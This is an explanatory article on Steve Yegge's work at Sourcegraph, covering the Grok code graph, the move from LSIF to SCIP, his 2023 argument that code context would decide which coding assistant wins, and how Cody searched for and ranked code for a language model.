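# Steve Yegge at Sourcegraph: Cody, code context and the move to Amp

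## Background: from Google's code index to Sourcegraph

Steve Yegge, an American programmer and essayist, worked from September 2022 to October 2025 at Sourcegraph, which sells tools for searching and reading large bodies of source code. He joined to work on code search, but within months the company was building Cody, a coding assistant that answers questions and suggests code while the programmer directs each step. Cody relies on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and code and produces text in reply to a prompt. In 2023 Yegge argued that such an assistant is only as good as the code it retrieves for the model, and that Sourcegraph's search index was a "data moat" that would keep Cody ahead. Two years later the company put its effort into Amp, a coding agent, which runs a model in a loop and lets it search, edit and test code until a task is done.

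Yegge's confidence in the index came from a long career in developer tools. He began in 1992 at GeoWorks, a small operating-system company. Three decades later, in *The Full Circle of Developer Productivity with Steve Yegge*, he told Gergely that its debugger was still the best he had used. He moved to Amazon in 1998, spent 13 years at Google from 2005, and then ran engineering teams at Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company, until 2020. Many programmers know him for his essays, especially an internal complaint about Google's approach to platforms that he accidentally posted publicly. His most relevant project here is Grok, which he started at Google in 2008.

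### Grok, a graph of Google's code

Engineers who came to Google from Microsoft in the mid-2000s complained that they could not find their way around its code. Yegge responded with Grok, according to his essay that Sourcegraph published in October 2022 to announce his arrival. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, has to work out what every name in the code refers to. Grok collected this information from the compilers that built Google's production software and merged it into a code graph, a database of how code elements relate, such as where a function is defined and which lines call it. Editors, code-review pages and scripts that changed code in bulk could then query the graph.

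Production compilers were chosen so that the analysis would agree with the product they build, according to the documentation of Kythe, the open-source project that grew out of Grok. A separately written analyser can misread the code in ways nobody notices. Merging the facts into one graph also saved work. *Scalable cross references across languages* (2017), a talk by the Kythe team, points out that developers can write a code browser or documentation generator once for such a graph, instead of once for each language.

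Most Google engineers met Grok through Code Search, an internal website that a different team had built. In their chapter on Code Search in *Software Engineering at Google*, Neubeck and St. John write that it began as a tool for matching text, and that Grok and Kythe cemented its place by adding cross-references and jumps to definitions. Their chapter supports Yegge's own favorable account of Grok, which he says on his career page had a 99.9% satisfaction rating inside the company.

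### What a text search misses

Suppose a programmer wants to rename a function called `settle`. Its definition is in a repository (a separately stored project) named `ledger`, and three other repositories, `billing`, `payroll` and `reports`, call it. A fifth repository, `support`, has an unrelated function of the same name. Here are some of the lines involved.

| Repository | Line of code | Text search for "settle" | Code graph |
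|---|---|---|---|
| `ledger` | `function settle(account)` | match | the definition |
| `billing` | `ledger.settle(account)` | match | a reference |
| `payroll` | `ledger.settle(account)` | match | a reference |
| `payroll` | `// settlement runs at midnight` | match | nothing |
| `support` | `dispute.settle()` | match | a different function |
| `reports` | `import { settle as closeOut } from "ledger"` | match | a reference |
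| `reports` | `closeOut(account)` | no match | a reference |

Text search compares characters. In an example from Google's guide to Code Search, a search for `foo()` without quotation marks also matches "food", because the search box treats the parentheses as part of a pattern. In the table, the search turns up a comment and a call to the wrong function, and the programmer has to read both to rule them out. With six thousand matches instead of six, this checking would be miserable.

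The search also misses the last line, because `reports` imports the function under another name. This does no harm in a rename, since only the import line has to change. But if the programmer added a second argument to `settle`, the missed call would break. A query to the graph returns every line the compiler has linked to that definition, whatever name the line uses, and no others.

The graph takes much more work to produce. *SCIP*, a programmer's notes on one format for storing such data, lists the requirements: a working build of the code, an indexing program for each language, and a pipeline to carry the results to wherever people query them. Text search needs none of these. As a compromise, many tools approximate references from names and syntax, which Yegge's essay calls "wrong".

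Indexing code was easier at Google than at most companies because Google had one build system, a few languages, and a single repository that nearly everyone could read. Other large companies have many of each, along with separate permissions, and Yegge estimated that the problem was orders of magnitude harder there. He had wanted to build a version for them, but Google would not fund it. Google did release Kythe as open source in 2015. In *What do you use Kythe for?* (Papadopulos and Fromberger, 2015), a mailing-list exchange from that September, Michael Fromberger of the Kythe team calls Kythe Grok's "direct descendant" and concedes that few tools used it yet. The central idea was therefore public, but companies with messy codebases still had no finished product to buy.

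### What Sourcegraph sold in 2022

Sourcegraph came closest. Beyang Liu had used Code Search as an intern at Google, and it was the tool he missed most after he left, he said in Latent Space's *The "Normsky" architecture for AI coding agents*, a late-2023 podcast interview with him and Yegge. He and Quinn Slack then worked together at Palantir, a data-analysis company, where they saw banks and other large clients struggle with codebases far worse than their own. They founded Sourcegraph in 2013.

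Sourcegraph's main product in 2022 was a search engine for code that covered all of a company's repositories at once. Its documentation describes full-text search for exact phrases or patterns. From a search result, a programmer could click a name to jump to its definition or list its uses. The first big customers ran the software on their own servers. Liu told Latent Space that the need for such a tool became impossible to ignore once a company had more than about 100 developers. Sourcegraph offered the software as open source and sold a paid edition to large companies.

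In an essay that reads like an enthusiastic recruiting pitch, Yegge wrote that more than 1.8 million developers had indexed 283 billion lines of code on Sourcegraph, a figure that was doubling roughly every eight months. He said its customers included four of the five "FAANG" companies (Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Google), four of the ten largest US banks, Uber, Reddit and the CERN team behind the Large Hadron Collider.

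Yegge thought Sourcegraph had mostly built search, the half of Google's system that he had not worked on. Its code graph looked weaker to him, and he blamed the format it was stored in.

### From LSIF to SCIP

The format was LSIF, the Language Server Index Format, which Microsoft announced in February 2019. A language server is a program that runs behind a code editor and responds to requests such as "go to definition". Sourcegraph had been running language servers for its customers, but they did not scale. *The Language Server Index Format (LSIF) at Sourcegraph, a year in review* (Fritz, 2020) describes regular outages at the company's largest customer in early 2019. With LSIF, an indexing program does the work in advance. It goes through the code once, usually as part of the automated build, and writes the results to a file. Sourcegraph loads the file into a database and can then respond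 within milliseconds.

Yegge had looked into this in 2021, when a board member of another startup asked him why the startup could not build its source-code analysis on Sourcegraph. He concluded that LSIF was "lossy" and could barely support Sourcegraph's own features, let alone a general platform. The essay does not list what was lost, but the format's purpose suggests an explanation. According to Sourcegraph's site for LSIF developers, the stored data exists to serve the requests that editors send to language servers. LSIF therefore keeps definitions, references and the text shown when a programmer hovers over a name. A compiler works out much more, such as the type of every expression, and a tool that needed those facts would not find them in an LSIF file.

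Sourcegraph's engineers had different complaints about LSIF, which gives every item in a file a number and records links between the numbers. According to the *SCIP* notes, software has to hold the whole structure in memory to follow the links, a person debugging it sees only meaningless digits, and re-indexing a single changed file produces numbers that clash with the old ones.

In June 2022 the company introduced a replacement, SCIP (pronounced "skip"), which uses readable strings instead of numbered links. Each time a name occurs in the code, the index records its position and a string that identifies the function, such as `npm ledger 1.0.0 src/index.ts/settle()`. Two occurrences refer to the same function if their strings are identical. To find every use of `settle`, Sourcegraph builds a table from strings to positions and looks up one entry. This works the same way whether the calls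 are in one repository or in four. The lookup also finds the line `closeOut(account)`, because the index records the string for `settle` there.

After compression, LSIF files were on average about four times the size of equivalent SCIP files. An engineer at Meta who connected SCIP to the company's own code database found it eight times smaller and three times faster to process than LSIF. Sourcegraph reports in *scip-typescript* that the time to index its own TypeScript code fell from about 40 minutes across 12 parallel jobs to about 5 minutes in one, though part of that improvement came from the new indexing program rather than the SCIP format.

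Yegge came across SCIP by chance while interviewing at Sourcegraph. Slack and Liu had approached him about leading their engineers, and they asked him to fix a bug or add a feature in the company's code. No other company had asked him to write code in a year of leadership interviews at more than 20 firms. He did the task in a hurry, with every tool he liked at hand, and used Sourcegraph about 50% more than all the others combined. In the server code he also saw that a few engineers were moving the system from LSIF to SCIP, and he wrote that Sourcegraph "has built Grok."

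This is an overstatement. Grok was a working service with a graph and many tools attached, while SCIP is a file format, and according to the same essay, Sourcegraph still converted SCIP data back to LSIF before using it in 2022. The published gains in size and speed also don't show that SCIP held more of what a compiler works out. SCIP won Yegge over because its designers had left room for indexing programs to collect more kinds of facts and for the format to carry them. Sourcegraph, which wanted to hire him, was already working on the expensive part of a project he had given up on. He told Gergely that he had "unfinished business" with developer tools, and doubted that any other company could have brought him out of retirement.

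SCIP has lasted. GitLab's *Code intelligence* documentation calls it the next evolution of tooling for indexing source code. In 2026, Sourcegraph handed the format to an independent committee that includes engineers from Meta and Uber, according to the company's *The future of SCIP*.

### From head of engineering back to programmer

Yegge started as head of engineering in September 2022, and his appointment was announced in October. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, about ten weeks after he joined, and he spent much of his time as a manager turning the company towards AI. In February 2024 he gave up the post to work on Cody as a software engineer. He left in October 2025, when Amp and the two founders split off from Sourcegraph. These dates come from Yegge's own career page. Other pages are less reliable about his role. IT Revolution's *Steve Yegge*, a conference organiser's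 list of his talks, lists him as head of engineering for one talk in 2025 and as an engineer for another.

He has explained the change most fully in *The Death of the Junior Developer, and Other Lessons Learned* (Yegge and Kim, 2024), a conversation with the author Gene Kim. He said that a manager one or two layers away from the work can keep up by asking people how things function, provided the manager has spent years with similar systems. Language models were new and changing fast, and he "didn't have the intuitions" for them, so he told his boss, Slack, that he had to get back to coding. His temperament probably made this easier. A year earlier he had told Gergely that leadership was for him "a means to an end", and he had gone from managing to programming before, when he left Amazon for Google.

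### Code as context for a language model

In his October 2022 essay, Yegge expected the SCIP index to supply training data for new models that would improve code search. The arrival of ChatGPT suggested a different use for the index, which was finding context for a model. A model's training does not normally include a company's private code, so a tool that helps with that code has to send the relevant parts, called the context, with each request.

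A model reads and writes text in tokens, which Yegge estimated in 2023 at about three to four characters each. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. A large company's code is far bigger than that, so the tool can include only part of it. Searching the codebase for the passages to include is called retrieval, and retrieval combined with the model's reply is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). One common retrieval method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages. A program can compare these lists to find passages about the same thing even when they have no words in common.

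Yegge described the difficulty to Latent Space as a chicken-and-egg problem in which a programmer wants to ask the model about some code but first has to explain the code to it. Sourcegraph had spent nearly ten years finding code for people who did not know where to look. In the same interview, Liu said his intuition was that much of what helped those people would also help a model.

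## The 2023 argument that context decides which assistant wins

Yegge turned this intuition into a prediction about the whole market in *Cheating is All You Need*, a March 2023 essay for Sourcegraph's blog. He spends most of it on programmers who doubted that language models mattered much. Some of them were his colleagues at Sourcegraph, where about two-thirds of the answers in an internal poll on using models for coding were negative or indifferent. He turns to which coding assistants will win only towards the end, and he warns readers at the start of the essay that this part contains a product plug and some recruiting.

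### From a small window to a data moat

His argument has five steps:

1. A model learns from a huge amount of text and code, but not from a company's private code.
2. An assistant can send private code along with a request, but the context window holds very little of a large codebase.
3. Competing assistants all have the same models, the same editors and the same customer code to work with, and they copy each other's interfaces.
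4. An assistant can therefore stand out only by choosing better code to put in the window.
5. Choosing that code is a search problem, and Sourcegraph had spent ten years on it.

Yegge concluded that every winner in AI would have a "data moat", meaning data that it could put in the context and its competitors could not. He expected this outside programming too, and thought that in sales software only Salesforce and a few other companies with large stores of data would be able to set themselves apart.

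The "cheating" in the title refers to a cheat sheet. Yegge compares the context window to an index card that a student may take into an exam on a whole textbook. The largest window he mentions held 32,000 tokens. At three to four characters each, that is 96,000 to 128,000 characters, which he rounds to 100,000. A codebase of a million lines, at 40 characters a line, has 40 million characters, so the largest window holds 0.25% of it, or about 2,500 lines. The smallest window he mentions, 4,000 tokens, holds 300 to 400 lines. An assistant that picked passages at random would almost never send the model the right ones.

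The window sizes were real, and the first step of the argument is hard to dispute, but the essay has much less to support the rest. Its one demonstration is a request to ChatGPT for a small program in Emacs Lisp, a niche language, that displays the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* and colors every word containing an "i" red. The program worked the first time. This was a good reply to colleagues who doubted that ChatGPT could write working code, but the task involved no private code or retrieval. Yegge says that the data moat is hard to explain and that he is taking "the faith-based route".

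He also overstates the fourth step when he writes that fetching the right data is the only way to affect the quality of a model's output. He has just described another way, fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own code. Yegge expected fine-tuning to become a business and thought assistants would need search as well.

### Cody's three-part moat

Events that spring seemed to support his view that models were interchangeable. In a leaked memo, a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, because open-source models were catching up. Yegge responded on Medium with "We're Gonna Need a Bigger Moat", which he summarized on 11 May in *Cody is Cheating* (2023), his second essay for the Sourcegraph blog. Meta had released its LLaMA model in February, and someone leaked its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in March. By Yegge's account,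 a variant that cost $300 to train soon reached 90% of ChatGPT's performance, though he does not say how anyone measured this. He expected models to become cheap and good enough for most purposes, so that an AI application would be a data moat plus a model that anyone could get.

Yegge described Cody's moat as embeddings plus the SCIP graph plus code search. With embeddings, for example, a programmer could ask where the login code is without knowing what it was called in the codebase.

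Yegge claimed that Cody was "easily 10 times better" with embeddings turned on, because without them it fell back on a keyword search with poor results. In the essay he reports no test and gives no before-and-after example, so the number is evidence of little beyond his enthusiasm. Embeddings were also the easiest part of the moat to copy, because any competitor could buy the same ones from OpenAI. In July 2023 he told Changelog, a software podcast, that Cody was using OpenAI's generic embeddings, and that he didn't think they were even designed for code. By version 5.3 of its software, Sourcegraph no longer supported embeddings in Cody Enterprise, the edition for large companies. Dropping them would be strange if they made the product ten times better, unless the company had found a good replacement.

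Yegge responded to the copying problem by arguing that Sourcegraph could use its code graph to make better embeddings than anyone else, by dividing code into more sensible passages and embedding the relationships between them. He promised white papers on the subject, but the only research he quoted was on GraphCodeBERT, a 2021 model trained on how values flow through a program. Its developers found that it attended more to this structure than to individual tokens when searching for code. This supports the general idea that structure helps, but it did not test Cody, and Yegge's description of generic embeddings two months later suggests that Sourcegraph had not yet put the idea into practice.

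### The comparison with Copilot

Many of Sourcegraph's customers wanted to know how Cody differed from GitHub Copilot, the best-known assistant at the time. Yegge called GitHub's code search "admirably close" to Sourcegraph's, but he dismissed GitHub's code graph as a poor imitation and its embeddings as a mess that could not handle more than one repository. As far as he knew, Copilot used none of the three and took its context from the last 20 or so files the programmer had opened.

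On this last point he was roughly right. That spring, GitHub (2023) explained in *How GitHub Copilot is getting better at understanding your code* that Copilot looked for context in the files open in the editor. It would therefore not send the model relevant code from a file the programmer had not opened. Models fast enough for Copilot could process about 6,000 characters, or 150 lines of 40 characters. GitHub was still experimenting with embeddings for private repositories.

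A Latent Space host recalled two examples from a comparison that Sourcegraph had published. When asked what an application did, Copilot named the tools used to build it, while Cody described its main functions. When asked how to start the application, Copilot suggested `npm start`, a command that many JavaScript projects define but this one did not. One would expect these mistakes from a model that was not given the code. But Sourcegraph chose the examples, so they don't show how often Copilot made such mistakes.

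Yegge got other things wrong. He believed Copilot used Codex and so wrote that it did not use an LLM, but Codex is an LLM that OpenAI developed from GPT-3. He also wrote that Copilot Chat, a conversational version, "appears to be vaporware". It entered a limited beta two months later and became generally available in December, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

The best measured comparison came late that year, when Liu told Latent Space that programmers accepted Cody's code completions about as often as Copilot's. The podcast's notes list a rate of up to 30% for Cody. Cody was using StarCoder, an open-source model, and Liu gave much of the credit to the context Sourcegraph supplied and a lot of work on prompts. If StarCoder was the weaker model, this is decent evidence that context can make up for it. But a tie falls short of the lead Yegge had claimed seven months earlier, when he promised to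 explain "why we will always be the leader". Completions are also a poor test of his argument, since the open file already contains much of what the model needs. Questions that span several repositories would have been a fairer test.

When the Changelog hosts asked about "always", Yegge said that being a leader could mean various things. He then gave a different reason for his claim, unrelated to an index: a small company can release rough but powerful features that a large one would hold back. He admitted that ten-person startups were already improving their interfaces faster than Sourcegraph. He also said that Cody made "a fair number of mistakes".

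### Whether an index is a moat

GitHub's experiments support the idea that context matters. When its engineers added matching code from other open files, programmers accepted 5% more of Copilot's suggestions. Acceptance rose by 10% when they added the code after the cursor as well as the code before it. Even a poor match was better than none. But all of this context came from files that were already open, so GitHub didn't need a company-wide index to find it. Yegge showed that an assistant needs a good source of context, but he wrote as if Sourcegraph's were the only one, when context can also come from the editor, a competitor's index, the programmer, or a model that runs its own searches.

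It is not clear that Sourcegraph had a data moat, even by Yegge's own definition. The code belonged to the customers, who could give any other company access to it. SCIP was an open format, which made it easier for others to adopt, yet Yegge listed openness among the platform's hard-to-reproduce advantages. Sourcegraph did have software that could index a hundred thousand repositories in many languages, and years of experience making it work. Yegge told Changelog that this was defensible because such a system takes so long to build. That is a good argument that Sourcegraph had a head start, but a competitor with enough money and time can catch up.

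GitHub's code search may not have to catch up completely with Sourcegraph's. Yegge argued that open-source models would undercut OpenAI and Google once they were good enough, even if they were never quite as good. The same could happen in code search. If GitHub's was already close in May 2023, many customers might soon find it good enough, especially those who kept all their code on GitHub.

The argument also depends on models staying interchangeable. Sourcegraph designed Cody to work with many models and let customers use their own accounts with model providers. Models were interchangeable in the sense that competing companies could pay for the same ones, so a better model would help everyone equally. This stops being true if the company that makes the best model also sells its own coding tool, or if a new model is so good at finding code that it needs little help from an index.

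Newer models have made a large difference. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The developers' gain in commits (saved sets of code changes) fell and then leveled off under two versions of the Opus model, then rose sharply after the third, Opus 4.5, came out. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to the better model, because it coincided with the model's release. Early users of Copilot's 2022 autocomplete, whose model did not change in the months studied, showed no similar rise.

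Yegge soon put more weight on the model. In his 2024 essay *The Death of the Junior Developer*, he argued that models had only recently become good enough to write most of a programmer's code through chat, naming GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The programmer Simon Willison, who summarized the essay, agreed with much of it but called Yegge "hardly an unbiased source" because he worked on Cody. That warning applies even more to the 2023 essays, which Yegge wrote partly to sell Cody.

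### Distrust of generated code and the fivefold gain

Some programmers told Yegge that they couldn't trust code from a model because it might have bugs. He replied that nobody can trust any code, whether it comes from a website, from elsewhere in the company or from themselves. Programmers have reviewers, tests and trial environments for this reason. This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject generated code outright, since the same checks can catch its bugs. But generated code can take longer to check than a programmer's own, because the reader first has to work out what it is meant to do.

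Yegge's estimate of the benefit did not include this time. He imagined a model drafting code that is 80% complete and a programmer finishing the last 20% by hand. The programmer would then be doing a fifth of the work and, he wrote, be "five times as productive".

This treats 80% of the code as 80% of the work. The easy parts of a program can take up most of the lines and much less of the time, and programmers also spend hours deciding what to build, tracking down bugs and talking to colleagues. Say the drafted part would have taken half the hours, and that writing the request and checking the draft adds back a tenth. The job now takes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the original time, so the gain is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

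| Share of the hours the draft replaces | Time spent on requests and checking, as a share of the original hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 5 times |
| 80% | 10% | 3.3 times |
| 50% | none | 2 times |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 50% | none |

If the draft replaces half the hours, even a perfect one that needs no checking can only double a programmer's output.

Demirer and colleagues measured something close to this using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Copilot's 2022 autocomplete, the tool in the study closest to what Yegge was writing about, raised lines changed by 228%, commits by 36% and software releases by only 10%. For developers who also used the coding agents of 2025, the combined gains were 180% in commits (2.8 times the earlier level) and 30% in releases. Lines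 of code went up about 17 times, so Yegge's fivefold gain was possible if one counted only lines of code.

The researchers attribute this to people still having to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. They drew their data mostly from public projects and could not measure software that companies build for their own use, which is much of what Cody's customers write.

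## How Cody found and chose code for the model

Sourcegraph released Cody as open source in March 2023 and made it generally available that December. Its engineers changed how Cody searched for code several times, but the general approach stayed much the same. *AI-assisted Coding with Cody* (Hartman, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024), a three-page paper for RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, describes this approach. A recommender system searches a huge collection for a few items that someone is likely to want, as YouTube does with videos. Cody recommends passages of code to a model.

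### One question, from search to answer

In May 2023 Yegge gave an example of a question for Cody: "Where is the SAML auth code in our codebase?" SAML is a standard that lets employees log in to many applications with one company account. Yegge's answer was that embeddings would find the code. The RecSys paper instead describes several kinds of search that can work on the same question. With invented file names, they might find the following:

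| Search | What it looks for | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | words from the question | `saml_handler.go`, which has "SAML" in its function names |
| Embeddings | passages with a similar meaning | `sso_login.go`, which checks signed login messages but never mentions SAML |
| Code graph | code linked to passages already found | `session.go`, which defines a function that the SAML handler calls |

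By June 2024, a small LLM helped Cody clean up the user's question before a keyword search, according to Sugi's *The anatomy of an AI coding assistant* (2024). It picked out file names, function names and key terms, and added variants of those terms, so "auth" might also become "authentication". Sourcegraph's search engine then ranked passages with an adapted version of BM25, according to Sourcegraph's *How Cody understands your codebase*. BM25 is a standard formula that gives a passage points for each search word it contains, with more points for rare words. "SAML" is much rarer than "code" in most codebases, so it counts for more.

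According to Sourcegraph's documentation page *Keyword Search*, Cody split the codebase into pieces of 20 to 30 lines for embedding. It computed an embedding for each piece in advance and, when a user asked a question, looked for the pieces whose embeddings were closest to the question's.

This first stage should miss as few relevant passages as possible, because the model never receives a passage that the searches fail to find. Engineers measure this by recall, the share of all relevant passages that a search returns. The searches should also find different relevant passages. Suppose ten passages matter for the SAML question, and keyword search and embeddings find six each. If they find the same six, recall is 60% and the second search adds nothing. If they have only two in common, together they find all ten.

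The first stage can return thousands of passages, most of them irrelevant, so the second stage tries to keep only the relevant ones. It is measured by precision, the share of kept passages that are relevant. If Cody keeps eight passages and six are relevant, precision is 75%. A separate model, much smaller than the one that writes the answer, processes the question with one passage at a time and predicts whether the passage is relevant. Cody can then keep every passage above a certain score, or take the highest-scoring ones until it reaches its token budget. Running this model on a whole codebase would be too slow, so the quicker searches come first.

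Sourcegraph's *Lessons from building AI coding assistants*, a plainer companion to the paper, compares the second stage to packing the most valuable items into a knapsack. Taking passages in order of score is only a rough solution, because one long file at the top of the list can use up the space for three short functions that are nearly as relevant. And because the ranking model scores each passage separately, it can rank two near-copies of the same function highly. Yegge told Latent Space in late 2023 that, before packing, Cody's engineers could also cut a function down to the few lines that mattered or have another model summarize it.

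Cody then builds a prompt from an instruction, the programmer's question and the chosen code. If the search has found the relevant code, the model can name the SAML handler and explain how it starts a user's session. Cody can check the answer before showing it, for example by confirming that the functions it mentions exist.

Not every version of Cody used all three searches. Sugi's account of chat in June 2024 covers keyword search and embeddings but not the code graph, the part of the moat that Yegge had said competitors would "struggle greatly" to match.

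### Autocomplete has less than a second

Programmers will wait a few seconds for a good answer in chat, but autocomplete has to make its suggestion before they type the next line. *The lifecycle of a code AI completion* (Spiess, 2023) gives the team's limit as one second from keystroke to suggestion, including the time the model takes. At first, three-quarters of single-line suggestions appeared within 1.8 seconds, and over several months the team cut that time to under 0.9 seconds.

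This left little time for searching, so Cody looked mainly at open tabs and recently viewed files. It compared a few lines above the cursor with successive passages in those files, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the lines above the cursor contain `validate`, `saml`, `response` and `user`, and another passage contains `parse`, `saml`, `response` and `issuer`, they share two of six distinct words and score 0.33. This measure is crude, but a computer can calculate it thousands of times in an instant.

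Cody then had several ranked lists to merge. It used reciprocal rank fusion, which looks only at a snippet's position in each list:

score = 1/(k + r₁) + 1/(k + r₂) + …

Here r₁ is the snippet's position in the first list, r₂ its position in the second, and so on. A snippet that is missing from a list gets nothing for it. The constant k, usually 60, keeps first place from counting for far more than second. With two lists and three snippets, the sums are:

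| Snippet | Place in list 1 | Place in list 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | missing | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |

The merged order is B, C, A. The method is fast and works even when the searches score their results on different scales. But it strongly favors snippets that several searches return. With k at 60, a snippet in 61st place on both lists beats one that is first on a single list. This partly conflicts with the idea that different searches should find different things.

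The team had tried using its embeddings index for autocomplete, but by October 2023 it was moving away from that approach. Cody's tie with Copilot on completions therefore doesn't support Yegge's claim that the company-wide index was a moat.

Yegge and Liu told Latent Space that a code graph for autocomplete was coming. Many completion errors came from using a variable of the wrong type, which a first-year student would avoid by looking up the definition. The new graph would look it up for the model. Liu said this eliminated many such errors, though he gave no numbers. The graph also did not need access to a company's build system. Yegge attributed this to "magic tricks" and did not explain how the graph worked without the compiler, which he had treated as essential a year earlier.

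### The 30% acceptance rate

Spiess called the completion acceptance rate the team's "most important metric" and reported that it was as high as 30%. Sourcegraph was still advertising this figure in December 2023, when Yegge (2023) wrote in *From RAG to Riches* that the acceptance rate is a terrible guide to how productive programmers are.

Yegge was right about this. The rate counts an accepted word the same as a whole function, and it still counts a suggestion that the programmer accepts and deletes a minute later. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to context. When Cody switched its completions from Claude Instant to StarCoder, suggestions arrived much faster and the acceptance rate went up. The team also tracked how much of each completion remained after later edits, which is a better measure, but Spiess gives no results for it.

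In the same essay, Yegge wrote that Cody had moved on from embeddings to "a whole squad of engines" for finding context. A customer would want to know how often Cody found the right code, which the number of engines doesn't measure either.

### Why nobody published a better number

Hartman and colleagues explain that this was hard to measure because whoever scores a search has to know which passages it should have found. For the SAML question, that takes a programmer who knows the codebase well, so a company can't hand the job to cheap online workers. Cody's users could mark a reply as unhelpful, but this did not show whether the search had missed the code or the model had misread it.

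The team also could not test a new version of the search by replaying real questions under the same conditions, because it lacked a full record of the code and context. The code was private, and some of the context, such as unsaved edits or the output of a command, existed only briefly and only on the programmer's computer.

The Cody team built its own tests. Sugi mentions about 90 questions on open-source repositories for testing chat, and the paper describes internal test sets for completions, edits, unit tests and chat. A program can check whether generated code parses, whether its types match, and whether a generated test runs. For open-ended answers, the team could have another LLM grade them.

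The paper clearly describes a sensible design but gives no performance figures for it, so it can't show whether Cody found better context than its competitors did.

Yegge is not one of the paper's eight authors, though Liu and Slack are. He had compared Cody to a recommender engine in the Latent Space interview ten months earlier, so the general idea was already circulating at the company. He also said in the interview that the team would need to test where to put each passage in the context window, since some models make better use of the beginning and others of the end. The paper's ranking stage ignores the order of the chosen passages.

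### Normsky, or context without agents

In the same interview, Liu made public his pet name for Cody's design, "Normsky". The name combines Peter Norvig, a Google researcher whom Liu associates with learning from data, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who stands for precise formal rules. Language models belong to Norvig's side, and compilers, parsers and the code graph belong to Chomsky's. Yegge recalled that the formal approach to AI had lost out in the 1990s because it did not scale. He thought it now did, and that Sourcegraph had both approaches.

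Normsky also stands for "non-agentic, rapid, multi-source code intelligence". Sources could include documents, logs and chat messages as well as code. "Non-agentic" was a dig at tools that let a model direct the search. Liu said Copilot seemed to answer questions about a whole workspace by asking the model what to look for, fetching some files, and asking again. He said this was slow, gave different results from one run to the next, and found context that was "not that good". Cody ran a few searches, perhaps followed some references, and called a model only to write the answer.

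Yegge was blunter, saying, "I'll believe in agents when somebody shows me one that works." Liu expected agents to arrive eventually, but he doubted that an LLM alone could direct them. He pointed out that nobody would build a top chess program from GPT-4 alone. The best ones search through possible moves systematically, and he thought a coding system should also search systematically and use the LLM for advice.

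Their caution was reasonable in 2023. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and never notices its mistakes will get through ten steps without an error only 35% of the time. At 99% a step, that rises to 90%, and a model that can spot and fix its own errors will do better still. Cody itself soon began using a model for a small part of the search, turning questions into keywords.

In the interview Yegge also changed "data moat" to "data pre-processing moat", a more accurate description of Sourcegraph's advantage. He meant software that could quickly break a customer's codebase into small, meaningful units and serve them up. People had taken the original term to mean that Sourcegraph had a huge amount of data.

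### Why Cody Enterprise dropped embeddings

In early 2024, Sourcegraph removed embeddings from Cody Enterprise "for now", as the company put it. Less than a year earlier, Yegge had claimed that embeddings made Cody ten times better. Sourcegraph replaced them with its ordinary search engine, combined with context from the programmer's open files.

The documentation for Sourcegraph's later versions lists the reasons for replacing embeddings with the search engine. Embeddings required customers to send their code to OpenAI, and someone had to set them up and refresh them as the code changed. The search engine could handle larger repositories and more of them, and Sourcegraph said its results were as good or better. The first three reasons are easy to believe, especially for a bank with 100,000 repositories, but Sourcegraph published no test to support the claim about quality.

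It may still be true, and Yegge may have seen a large improvement in 2023. According to Sourcegraph's documentation on keyword search, embeddings covered all of a company's repositories, while basic keyword search covered only files in the programmer's workspace. Much of the benefit of turning on embeddings could therefore have come from searching more code. Keyword search had the same advantage once the company-wide search engine was connected to Cody.

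Cody's Free and Pro users could still turn on embeddings in VS Code, with the index stored on their own computers, and Sugi describes a mix of keyword search and embeddings as the default in June 2024. GitHub, by contrast, later trained a new embedding model for Copilot, specifically for code, which it says improved retrieval quality by 37.6%. Sourcegraph moved away from embeddings because of cost, privacy and scale for its largest customers, so its decision is weak evidence against embeddings in general.

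### Can a large window replace the search?

Yegge's argument was based on models having a small context window. If a model could read the whole codebase, Cody would not need to choose which code to give it. Sourcegraph tested this in 2024 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a window of a million tokens. Sourcegraph's *Toward infinite context for code* compares a version of Cody using this model with the version customers had on 20 September 2024, which had a 10,000-token window in the examples.

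The team asked both versions a set of technical questions. It had listed the essential facts for each question, such as the files that define a login page, and it measured how many of them each answer contained. It also scored the answers for concision, helpfulness and the number of false statements. The version with the large context window did better on every measure. The rate of false statements fell from 18.97% to 10.48%, according to Dharmadhikari, Bailey and Liu (2024), in *Supercharging AI Coding Assistants with Gemini Models' Long Context*, an article on Google's developer blog.

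That is a big drop, but the larger window may not account for all of it. Google's article describes the test as isolating the benefit of more context, but neither account shows that the two versions used the same model. Their prompts may also have differed. Sourcegraph attributes one hesitant answer from the ordinary version to its prompt, which had told the model not to treat the context as authoritative. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the result.

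The result shows how quickly models were changing. In 2023 Spiess had reported that irrelevant code could make completions worse. A year later the team filled the model's context window with up to a hundred times as much text, most of it presumably irrelevant to any one question, and the answers improved.

Sourcegraph replied that large context windows could replace local search for codebases under 4 megabytes, which is roughly a million tokens, or 100,000 lines of 40 characters. In a larger repository, the long-context version filled its window with files near the one the programmer had open and missed relevant facts in distant folders, so a codebase of that size still needed a search that covered all of it.

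Processing so much text was also slow and expensive. With about a megabyte of context, the model took 30 to 40 seconds to begin its answer. The team cut this to about 5 seconds by having the model process the code in advance and storing the result. A stable block of surrounding code came first and made up about 90% of the context, followed by a record of what the programmer had been doing. Although this version was designed for a huge context window, it still used search results from further away, which came last because they changed with every question.

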